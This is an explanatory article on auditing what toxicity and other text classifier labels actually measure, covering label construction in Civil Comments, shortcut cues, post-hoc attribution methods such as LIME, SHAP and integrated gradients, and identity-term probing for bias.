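# Auditing what a text classifier's label encodes: post-hoc explanations and their failures

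## What does it mean to ask what a label encodes?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or "AI-generated" or "human-written". Newspapers use classifiers to moderate reader comments, AI developers use them to filter language model training data, and social scientists use them to measure how people treat each other online. The most influential toxicity classifier, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

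A label is named for what its makers wanted to detect. The program contains only a rule for turning text into a number, and that number can measure something other than what the name describes. Asking what a label encodes means asking which properties of a text raise or lower the number, and whether those properties belong to the thing the name refers to. A cue is any property that a classifier might respond to, such as a word, a topic or a style of writing.

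### From text to score to label

A typical modern classifier splits a text into words or pieces of words, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through layers of arithmetic to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic by comparing the model's scores with labels that people gave to the same texts and adjusting the constants in many small steps to reduce the difference. The user picks a threshold t, and the classifier labels a text x "toxic" if its score f(x) is at least t.

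The choice of t matters a good deal. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already judged. With the threshold at 0.6, it flagged 3.8% of the comments and caught 35% of those the raters called toxic. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, was 1.2%. They then lowered the threshold, without changing the function, until Detoxify flagged as many comments as the raters did. It now caught 54% of the toxic comments, and its false-positive rate rose to 3.8%.

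The probability that a comment is toxic also depends on how common toxic comments are where it was posted, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean "80% likely to be toxic". According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real comment section resembles. If 0.8 meant four-to-one odds of toxicity in that dataset, the same evidence would give a probability of about 26% in a forum where 8% of comments are toxic.

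Because thresholds are arbitrary, researchers often report AUC, which doesn't depend on one. AUC is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random non-toxic text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still flag far too many texts at the chosen threshold.

### Four stages from idea to model

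Four stages separate the idea of toxicity from the function a computer runs, and the meaning of "toxic" can shift at each. The Civil Comments data, a public archive of news comments used to train many toxicity classifiers, shows all four.

A construct is the concept that a label's makers want to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out that researchers can't directly observe constructs such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, so they have to make assumptions to infer them from things they can observe. Height is easier to measure because, if a ruler's errors aren't biased in either direction, the average of many readings converges on the person's height. The average of many toxicity ratings also converges, but only on how those raters answer the question they were given, which may differ from the construct.

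Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition is contested. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so some people evidently keep reading material that makes others leave.

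In an invented example, a man comments under an article about marriage that his husband has beaten him at chess again, and an old friend replies, "You two gay old fools deserve each other!" The couple laugh and nobody leaves the discussion, so the reply is not toxic under Jigsaw's definition.

According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, the Civil Comments archive holds comments posted between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites. Jigsaw later added judgements by crowd workers, who rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) report up to ten raters per comment, with more for selected comments; in the threads that Yue and Vance studied, two thirds of the comments had exactly four. The released value is the fraction of raters who chose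 "toxic" or "very toxic". Researchers usually call a comment toxic when that fraction is at least one half, and use the result as the gold label, the human judgement that serves as the reference for what a text's label should be.

Several things changed between Jigsaw's definition and the final label. The definition is about "someone" leaving, but the raters were asked whether the comment would make *you* leave. The definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the published annotation scheme, as Hartmann and colleagues read it, required only one of the two. With four raters, a two-two split counts as toxic, but it would count as non-toxic under a rule of "more than half". The raters also saw each comment without the one it answered. Another research team later collected new judgements on about 10,000 of the replies from raters who did see the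 earlier comment. By the figures in Yue and Vance, those raters found 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. The second round used different raters, so context may not explain the whole drop, but the choice of raters alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

What a label encodes also depends on who the raters are. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) trained separate models on labels from a control pool, an LGBTQ pool and an African-American pool. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was better than the control model at giving harmless comments that contained "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" lower toxicity scores than toxic comments without those words.

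Gold labels are noisy even within one pool of raters. When Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others on the same comment, the single rater flagged 60% of the comments that the majority called toxic and 6.5% of the rest. A classifier that sometimes disagrees with the gold label may be doing no worse than a person.

Four strangers who have never heard of the game label the chess reply. Two choose "toxic", one chooses "hard to say" and one chooses "not toxic", so the fraction choosing "toxic" is 0.5. The gold label is "toxic".

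Labeled data contains regularities that nobody designed. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report that 8% of 1.8 million comments were labeled toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men, 21% of those that mention transgender people, and 28% of those that mention homosexuality. (Models preselected some of the comments for identity rating, so the figures describe this dataset better than they describe comment sections in general.) Mentioning a group isn't rude, but people who post abuse often aim it at particular groups, so a group's name and the toxic label appear together, as they do in the chess reply containing "gay".

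The last stage is the function that the model learned. Ordinary training uses only texts and labels, not Jigsaw's definition. A rule that adds to the score whenever "gay" appears will reduce the training error, and Borkan and colleagues expect an unconstrained system to pick up simple rules like this. They tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on artificial sentences, comparing harmless ones that contained the word "homosexual" with toxic ones that didn't. The AUC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing, because the harmless sentence scored higher more often than not. A later version, trained with added non-toxic examples containing such words, reached 0.91.

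In the invented case, a model trained on comments like the chess reply gives "My brother is gay and you would like him" a score of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5. The label is still called "toxic", but it now marks text with words that are common in comments rated rude by at least half of a few strangers who read them out of context.

### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

Regularities in the data are easy to confuse with the function the model has learned, because the regularities are much easier to count. A spreadsheet is enough to find that a word correlates with a label, but finding out whether a particular model uses that word requires examining the model itself.

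Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether classifiers rely on the cues that correlate with labels in their training data. They trained two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten cues that each correlate with one of these labels, such as a negation in the second sentence. They then used a language model to make counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes that remove a cue without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. The test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The three cues confirmed only for BERT had odds ratios, which compare the odds of the label with and without the cue, of about 3 to 8, but their effect on RoBERTa was under three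 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models had the same training data, so counting cues in that data could not have revealed this difference.

The cue with the highest odds ratio, about 10, failed the test on both models. The average fall in probability was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for one of the confirmed cues, and the cue appears in only 1% of the contradiction examples. It is therefore safer to conclude that the test did not show the models use this cue than to conclude that they do not use it.

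Film reviews gave a clearer null result. Words like "excellent" and "worst" had odds ratios of around 5. Yet removing the words while preserving the sentiment did not noticeably change the classifier's output for any of the 13 word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test, apparently because the rest of the review was enough to determine it.

A model can also use a cue that its users never gave it. Yue and Vance gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a general-purpose language model, the raters' question and definitions, but no labelled examples. Among comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku's labels varied with second-person wording much more than a human rater's did, even though it had been given the definitions.

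### Two things called a proxy

People who worry that a label is "only a proxy" may mean either of two things. One is that the classifier internally uses a cue in place of the construct, such as the word "gay" in place of rudeness. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the construct is called a shortcut.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends as much on what the label is meant to measure as on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava identified ten cues in Civil Comments classifiers, including frequent use of "you" and derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Edits that removed the frequent use of "you" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 40 points, and edits that removed the derogatory words lowered it by about 67 points. These figures are upper limits for each cue, because the edits often removed several cues together. The paper treats both cues as spurious.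 That seems right for "you" but doubtful for "idiot", since most people would count calling someone an idiot as a rude comment.

A label becomes a proxy outside the classifier, when a person uses it to measure a category that is broader than the intended one, or different from it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of using recorded income to measure socioeconomic status. This assumes both that income is equivalent to status and that the record is accurate. The second assumption can be true even if the first is false. Researchers have also used toxicity scores as proxies for hate speech and political incivility. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), toxicity scores distinguished stigmatising texts from others with an AUC of only 0.60.

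The two problems need different solutions. Better training data may remove a shortcut, but it will not help a study of stigma that measures toxicity, because even a perfect toxicity classifier would measure the wrong category.

### What kind of explanation an auditor can get

Auditors usually start work after a model has been trained, so they depend on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training without changing the model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, contrast these with intrinsic methods, which rely on a model designed to be interpretable. Post-hoc methods can be used on classifiers already in use, but critics doubt that any explanation of a model not designed to be interpretable can be truthful.

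Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some explain a single prediction, such as why one comment scored 0.7. Feature attribution does this by giving each word a share of the score. Others describe a whole label, for example by stating that mentions of religion tend to raise the "toxic" score across all texts. An auditor cannot assume that explanations of single predictions together describe the whole label, because a word can push one comment over the threshold and have no effect in a thousand others.

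An auditor who has only a model's outputs can send in texts and compare the scores, while one with access to the internals can also inspect the model's parameters and the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Perspective's outside users had only the outputs, so they could easily miss that the service scored just the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation left out, or that Jigsaw had retrained the model, which it didn't always announce. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so an audit of the earlier version would not have accurately described the later one.

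An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model responds to, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have one without the other. Madsen and colleagues draw a similar line between "functionally-grounded" and "human-grounded" evaluation, and they warn that explanations that are easier to understand may reflect the model less well. Suppose an explanation of the chess reply highlights "fools". Almost anyone would accept it, since "fools" is the rude word. But if the score stays at 0.7 when "fools" becomes "friends" and drops to 0.2 when "gay" is removed, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

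## Which words push a text toward the label?

Removing "gay" from the chess reply and comparing the scores before and after is the simplest form of feature attribution. Other methods also give each word a number for its contribution to the score, but different methods can give the same word quite different numbers. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong, because they define "contribution" differently.

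An invented example shows the differences. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives the harmless sentence "My Muslim neighbour is angry about the parking" a score of 0.70. Removing only "angry" lowers the score to 0.60, removing only "Muslim" lowers it to 0.50, and removing both lowers it to 0.10.

### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion is the difference between the score of the full text x and the score of the same text without word i:

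occlusion(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

"Muslim" gets 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and "angry" gets 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The auditor needs only the classifier's outputs, so Perspective's outside users could have done this with 21 requests for a 20-word comment.

The two numbers add up to 0.30, but removing both words lowers the score by 0.60. The words overlap, so removing one does little while the other remains and keeps the score at 0.50 or more. If the threshold is 0.5, removing just one word doesn't change the label. If either word alone were enough to give 0.70, occlusion would assign zero to both, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

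### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

One way to catch overlap is to remove several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words that remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME chooses the numbers w to minimise

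Σ π(z) × [f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]²

where the first sum runs over the copies z, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight π(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The attribution for word i is wᵢ. LIME also limits how many words can have a non-zero w, so that a person can read the result.

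With two words, there are only four possible copies. Suppose the full sentence has weight 1, each copy missing one word has weight 0.5, and the copy missing both has weight 0.1. The best linear model starts at 0.30 and adds 0.26 for "Muslim" and 0.16 for "angry". It predicts 0.72 for the full sentence and 0.30 for the sentence without either word, while the classifier gave 0.70 and 0.10. No linear model can match all four scores, because each word adds less when the other is present.

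LIME's attributions depend heavily on the weights, and so on σ, which the auditor has to choose. If all four copies had equal weight, the attributions would be 0.35 and 0.25. If the copy without either word had almost no weight, they would approach 0.20 and 0.10, the same as occlusion. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a classifier may be too non-linear for any linear model to describe, even close to the original text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing that figure with the explanation.

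Their main text example was a classifier that learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but when they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When they removed the message headers, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters instead.

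Ribeiro and colleagues next collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful words by hand. It did worse on newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone comparing the two on newsgroup posts alone would have picked the wrong one. Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise were good at picking the right one when they saw explanations from both side by side. Other crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion, over three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total.

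The headers account for only part of the problem, since even the cleaned classifier scored almost 20 points lower on web pages than on newsgroup posts. Once someone suspects "Posting", a simple count can show that it predicts the atheism label. LIME was useful because it picked this word out of a vocabulary too large to check by hand.

### Sharing out the whole rise

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For a text classifier, the players are words and the payoff is the rise in the score. The method starts with all the words missing, adds them back one at a time, records how much each one raises the score, and averages each word's result over every possible order.

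The parking sentence has two orders. If "Muslim" comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, a gain of 0.50, and "angry" then adds 0.10. If "angry" comes first, it adds 0.40, and "Muslim" then adds 0.20. The averages are:

"Muslim": (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35

"angry": (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25

These add up to 0.60, the whole difference between the sentence with both words and the sentence with neither. For a text with n words, the general formula is

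φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those words are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before i in a random order.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that occlusion is one term of this sum, the one in which every other word is already present. So 0.20 and 0.35 are both correct for "Muslim", since the first is how much the score would change if the writer deleted only that word and the second is how much of the 0.60 rise to attribute to the mention of a religion. Occlusion doesn't give the second figure because it leaves half of the rise unassigned. In other cases, it assigns more than the total rise. If the score rose from 0.10 to 0.70 only when both words were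 present, occlusion would give each word 0.60, which adds up to twice the rise, while the Shapley values would be 0.30 each.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. All of these methods describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number per word. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

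- The starting value and the word scores add up to the classifier's actual output.
- A word that is absent from the text gets zero.
- If the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, the word's score does not fall.

LIME with its usual weights can fail the first of these, as it did above when it predicted 0.72 for a sentence that scored 0.70. But the proof assumes that the auditor has already defined the classifier's score when some words are "missing". SHAP defines it as the classifier's expected output given the words that are present. An auditor can only approximate this, and different approximations give different Shapley values for the same text.

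The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of words, which is more than a million for a 20-word comment. Kernel SHAP, a faster version from the same paper, fits a linear model to altered copies just as LIME does, but changes the weights. A copy that keeps k of n words gets

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a ten-word text, a copy that keeps nine words has a weight of 0.1, a copy that keeps five has 0.0014, and a copy that keeps only one has 0.1 again. LIME gives little weight to a nearly empty copy because it is so unlike the original, but Kernel SHAP needs such copies to find out what a word does on its own. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights give exactly the Shapley values if the model includes every possible copy and fits the full and empty texts exactly. In practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of copies,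 so its results are estimates.

### Using the model's gradients

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a classifier's outputs. An auditor who has the model itself can also use gradients. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient for each number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every word in the text.

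Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient,

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

and adds up the results for each word. If the classifier is linear, these products account for the whole score, apart from any constant. Most classifiers aren't linear, and then the gradient describes only the slope at the text itself, which may be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. A comment full of insults may be in the same position: its score is already close to 1, and a slight change to any one insult barely moves it.

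Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path to the text from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any text:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, so x gets the full credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which all the numbers that represent words are zero. No real text gives the network that input, and a different baseline can give different attributions. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the auditor can check that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

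Gradients depend on how the score changes between the four cases for the parking sentence, so the four scores alone are not enough to calculate them. Suppose that m and a each run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and that the score is 0.10 + 0.50m + 0.40a − 0.30ma, which fits all four cases. With both words present, the slope is 0.20 for m and 0.10 for a, so gradient times input matches occlusion. Along the straight path from neither word to both, the slopes average 0.35 and 0.25, so integrated gradients matches Shapley values.

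This agreement isn't guaranteed, because another function could match the same four scores but have different gradients. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because a slight change to the second wouldn't affect the output anywhere on the path. The Shapley values are equal, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have risen. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

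They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. An auditor can use these proofs to learn what a method assumes, but not to decide which assumptions fit the question at hand.

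Integrated gradients can also reveal odd cues in text, as LIME did. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" pushed questions toward the label for numbers, as it should. But "charles" pushed a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley toward the yes/no label, even though a person's name has no bearing on whether a question calls for a yes or no.

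| Method | Access | Question | "Muslim" | "angry" | Cost for a 20-word text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | How far does the score fall if only this word goes? | 0.20 | 0.10 | 21 runs |
| LIME, with the weights above | Outputs | Which simple sum best imitates the classifier on similar texts? | 0.26 | 0.16 | Often thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | Outputs | What does the word add on average, over all orders? | 0.35 | 0.25 | Over a million runs if exact |
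| Gradient times input | Gradients | What does the slope at this text imply for the word? | 0.20* | 0.10* | 1 gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | What does the word add as the whole text fades in from the baseline? | 0.35* | 0.25* | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

\* For the function assumed above.

### From single texts to a whole label

To find out which words matter for a label in general, an auditor runs one of these methods on many texts, collects all the scores for each word, and combines them into a ranking. The way of combining them can decide which words come out on top. Suppose an auditor has scored 10,000 comments and looks at four words:

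| Word | Occurrences | Score each time | Sum | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 20,000 | 0.002 | 40 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| "idiot" | 60 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "poltroon" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "sick" | 200 | +0.30 in half, −0.30 in half | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes the problems in the first three rows. Attribution scores are noisy, and if an auditor sums them, the noise can add up enough to put a word as common as "the" at the top. Averaging removes common words' advantage but favours rare words, so a word that happened to matter in a single comment can come first.

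Their own method starts from Anchor, a relative of LIME. Anchor randomly replaces the other words in a text and counts a word as an "anchor" if the label nearly always survives as long as that word stays. Mor and colleagues then score each word as

(1/α) × (its share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all non-anchors)

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. Take α = 0.5. If "the" makes up 2% of the anchors but 5% of the non-anchors, it scores −0.01. A word that occurs once has a tiny share of either, so it scores close to zero. To test a ranking, they delete the top words from the texts and measure how far the classifier's probability falls, and their rankings did better on this test than simple sums or averages. When they analysed a spam classifier for Amazon reviews of toys and games, "Christmas" was among the ten words that did most to produce the spam label.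 A ranking like this doesn't reveal why a word matters, so somebody would still have to read the reviews.

A simpler remedy for rare words is to require a minimum number of occurrences. *BiPETE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts addiction risk from health records, ranks only items that appear in at least 1% of the cases in each group it compares. The same rule would be risky in a toxicity audit, because the ranking would omit a slur that occurred in 90 of 10,000 comments.

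"Sick" poses a different problem because, in the invented data, it raises the score when used as an insult and lowers it when someone writes about a sick child, and the two effects cancel out. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the two obvious ways to combine scores, though for sensor-like data rather than text. One formula averages the scores and then drops the sign, which deliberately gives less weight to features with mixed effects. The other drops the signs before averaging, which finds the most active features but loses the direction of their effects. An auditor can recover the direction afterwards. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), whose word scores have no sign, does this by masking a word everywhere in a patient's notes and checking which way the output moves. Even then, a single direction for "sick" would be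 wrong about half the time. *BiPETE* leaves out any item whose average effect has opposite signs in the two groups, which makes the ranking tidier but drops the items that depend on context.

Context can also distort the ranking of a word whose effect never changes sign. In the parking example, removing "Muslim" lowers the score by 0.20 if "angry" is present and by 0.50 if it isn't. In a large collection of similar sentences, the average effect of "Muslim" would be 0.47 if 10% of the sentences containing it also contained "angry", and 0.23 if 90% did. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a ranking depends on the auditor's choice of texts as well as on the classifier.

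Making several word rankings instead of one can keep some of the context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) studies classifiers meant to detect whether a person or an AI wrote one side of a conversation. It groups the word scores by dialogue act, which is what a remark does in the conversation, such as asking for something or saying thanks. In a deletion test, these separate rankings identified the words that mattered for individual predictions better than one overall ranking did, on every dataset and for both labels.

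### An audit of a toxicity label

In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a ranking of this kind to audit an early version of Detoxify, which Yue and Vance later ran on news comments. The early version was trained on Wikipedia comments, and they wanted to know how far it relied on protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race, religion and sex. They had reason to suspect that it did, because it gave a probability of 0.88 to a remark praising a modern city where "If you are gay, you are not judged".

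The Explainer, the first of NLPGuard's three parts, ranks the words. Greco and colleagues ran Detoxify on 153,164 comments, and it labelled 36,148 of them toxic. They scored the words in the toxic comments with both SHAP and integrated gradients, then averaged each word's scores over its occurrences. They used the average so as not to miss rare but important words, and accepted that it would favour rare words. They kept the top 400 words, roughly a tenth of the total, because deleting words further down the ranking made less difference to the classifier's accuracy.

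The two methods agreed on 307 of the 400 words, or 77%. This gives some support to the ranking, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than a test on a classifier with a known cue. Integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text and SHAP about 30. On a single graphics processor, the toxic comments would take two hours with integrated gradients and twelve and a half days with SHAP. Integrated gradients was also slightly better at ranking the most important words first, and Greco and colleagues used it from then on.

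The second part, the Identifier, sorts the 400 words by the nine protected characteristics in the UK's Equality Act 2010. The number of protected words depended on who did the sorting:

| Who sorted the words | Protected words out of 400 |
|---|---|
| First expert | 72 |
| Second expert | 66 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model | 93 |
| Crowd workers | 108 |
| Ready-made list of 51 terms | 9 |

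GPT-3.5-Turbo classified 23% of the most predictive words as protected attributes, which is the study's headline figure. The experts' count would put it at 17% or 18%. The ready-made list would have missed nearly all of these words, including "headscarf", which GPT-3.5-Turbo linked to religion. An auditor who tests only words from a standard list could easily conclude that a classifier has no problem.

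The 23% is a share of words, not decisions. The word ranked 400th counts as much as the word ranked first, and some of the 400 may appear in only a handful of comments. To find out how many comments are affected, an auditor would have to remove the words and count how many labels change. Also, not every protected word is a shortcut. "Gay" and a homophobic slur both refer to sexual orientation, but almost any definition of toxicity would include the slur.

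The Identifier also classifies words without their context. Greco and colleagues point out that "black" can describe a person or a desk. In a preliminary test, they gave the language model up to ten sentences containing each word, and the results matched those from the word alone 75% of the time.

The third part, the Moderator, changes the training data so that a new classifier will rely less on the protected words. The most effective version deleted every training example that contained any of the 93 protected words, about 6,000 out of 160,000. After retraining, the top 400 contained 37 protected words, down from 93, and the classifier was about as accurate as before. Deleting only the words left 40. Replacing them with similar words left between 56 and 80, perhaps because a word similar to a protected word is often protected too.

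Only 16 of the 37 remaining words were among the original 93. The new classifier may have learned to use the other 21 as substitutes when the first set became unavailable. Alternatively, some of the 21 may have been just below the cut-off in the original classifier and moved into the top 400 with the same influence as before, filling places left by the 77 protected words that dropped out. Greco and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by comparing each word's score before and after retraining, but they report only the counts.

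## What happens to the label when related words are swapped in?

A word ranking can include only words that occur in the auditor's texts, and an auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats Sikhs may find few comments that mention them. Term probing avoids this problem. The auditor chooses a set of related terms, such as the names of religions, puts each one in the same place in the same text, and compares the scores.

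The invented sentence "My Muslim neighbour is angry about the parking" scored 0.70. Suppose it scores 0.56 with "Christian" in place of "Muslim". Almost any change of word moves the score a little, so to judge whether this gap of 0.14 is large, the auditor also tries words that nobody expects to matter. Suppose "tall" gives 0.51, "elderly" 0.54, "new" 0.49 and "left-handed" 0.53. These scores differ by at most 0.05, so the gap between the two religions is almost three times the largest gap between neutral words. If the neutral scores had ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, a gap of 0.14 would mean very little.

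One sentence could be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the swap in many texts and takes the average:

effect of a compared with b = average over texts x of [f(x with a) − f(x with b)]

Swapping also keeps the sentence grammatical, which deletion often doesn't. Deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" leaves "I am a", and the classifier may respond to the broken grammar.

A word swap can easily change two things at once. In an example from a TensorFlow tutorial, "I am a lesbian" has a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" has a score of 0.2. The sentences differ in both gender and sexual orientation, so the gap of 0.31 could come from either. Adding "I am a woman" and "I am a gay man" would help separate the two effects.

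### Templates with a gap for an identity

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) applied term probing to toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw, where early versions had given "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The training data was 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

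The team listed 51 identity terms by hand and inserted them into templates. Some templates were harmless, such as one stating that people of a given identity are just like everyone else, and others were toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by the term. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so a classifier that ignored the terms would make the same errors on each. Dixon and colleagues measured how far a classifier departs from this with

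Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the false-positive rate on all the harmless sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing term t. A second sum does the same for missed toxic sentences. A total of 5.1 over 51 terms could mean that every term is off by ten percentage points, or that a few are off by far more, so an auditor still has to look at the terms one by one.

These sums depend on the threshold. AUC doesn't, but it can miss the problem entirely if the auditor calculates it for each term separately. Dixon and colleagues showed this with simulated scores for comments about tall, average and short people. The simulated classifier gave higher scores to all comments containing "short", whether toxic or harmless. The AUC was 0.93 within each of the three groups, because toxic comments still tended to score higher than harmless ones from the same group. When they pooled the groups, the AUC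 fell to 0.79. To calculate their solution, pinned AUC, the auditor mixes the comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two groups.

To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly and retrained the classifier. The AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

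The templates are short and blunt, unlike most real comments. A classifier could correctly classify "I hate all" followed by any identity term and still misclassify a long argument about gay marriage. Two years later, Borkan and colleagues used real comments from the Civil Comments data. However, real comments about different groups also differ in topic, length and tone, so a gap between groups no longer isolates the effect of the term.

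### Swaps in real comments

An auditor can make controlled word swaps in real text. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures and recorded how a toxicity classifier's scores changed. They assumed that a comment's toxicity generally shouldn't depend on which famous person it is about, but the classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

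The effects were smaller in the real comments. On Reddit, some names raised the score by just over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Across the four sources, the gap between the highest and lowest score for the same comment averaged 0.10 to 0.12. That gap grows with the number of names tried, so the standard deviation, about 0.02, better describes the effect of a typical swap. An identity term that moved this classifier's scores by 0.02 would have no more effect than an ordinary change of name.

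Small shifts can still change many labels. For each threshold, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared A, the set of comments flagged with the original pronoun, with B, the set flagged after the swap:

distance = 1 − (comments in both A and B) / (comments in A or B)

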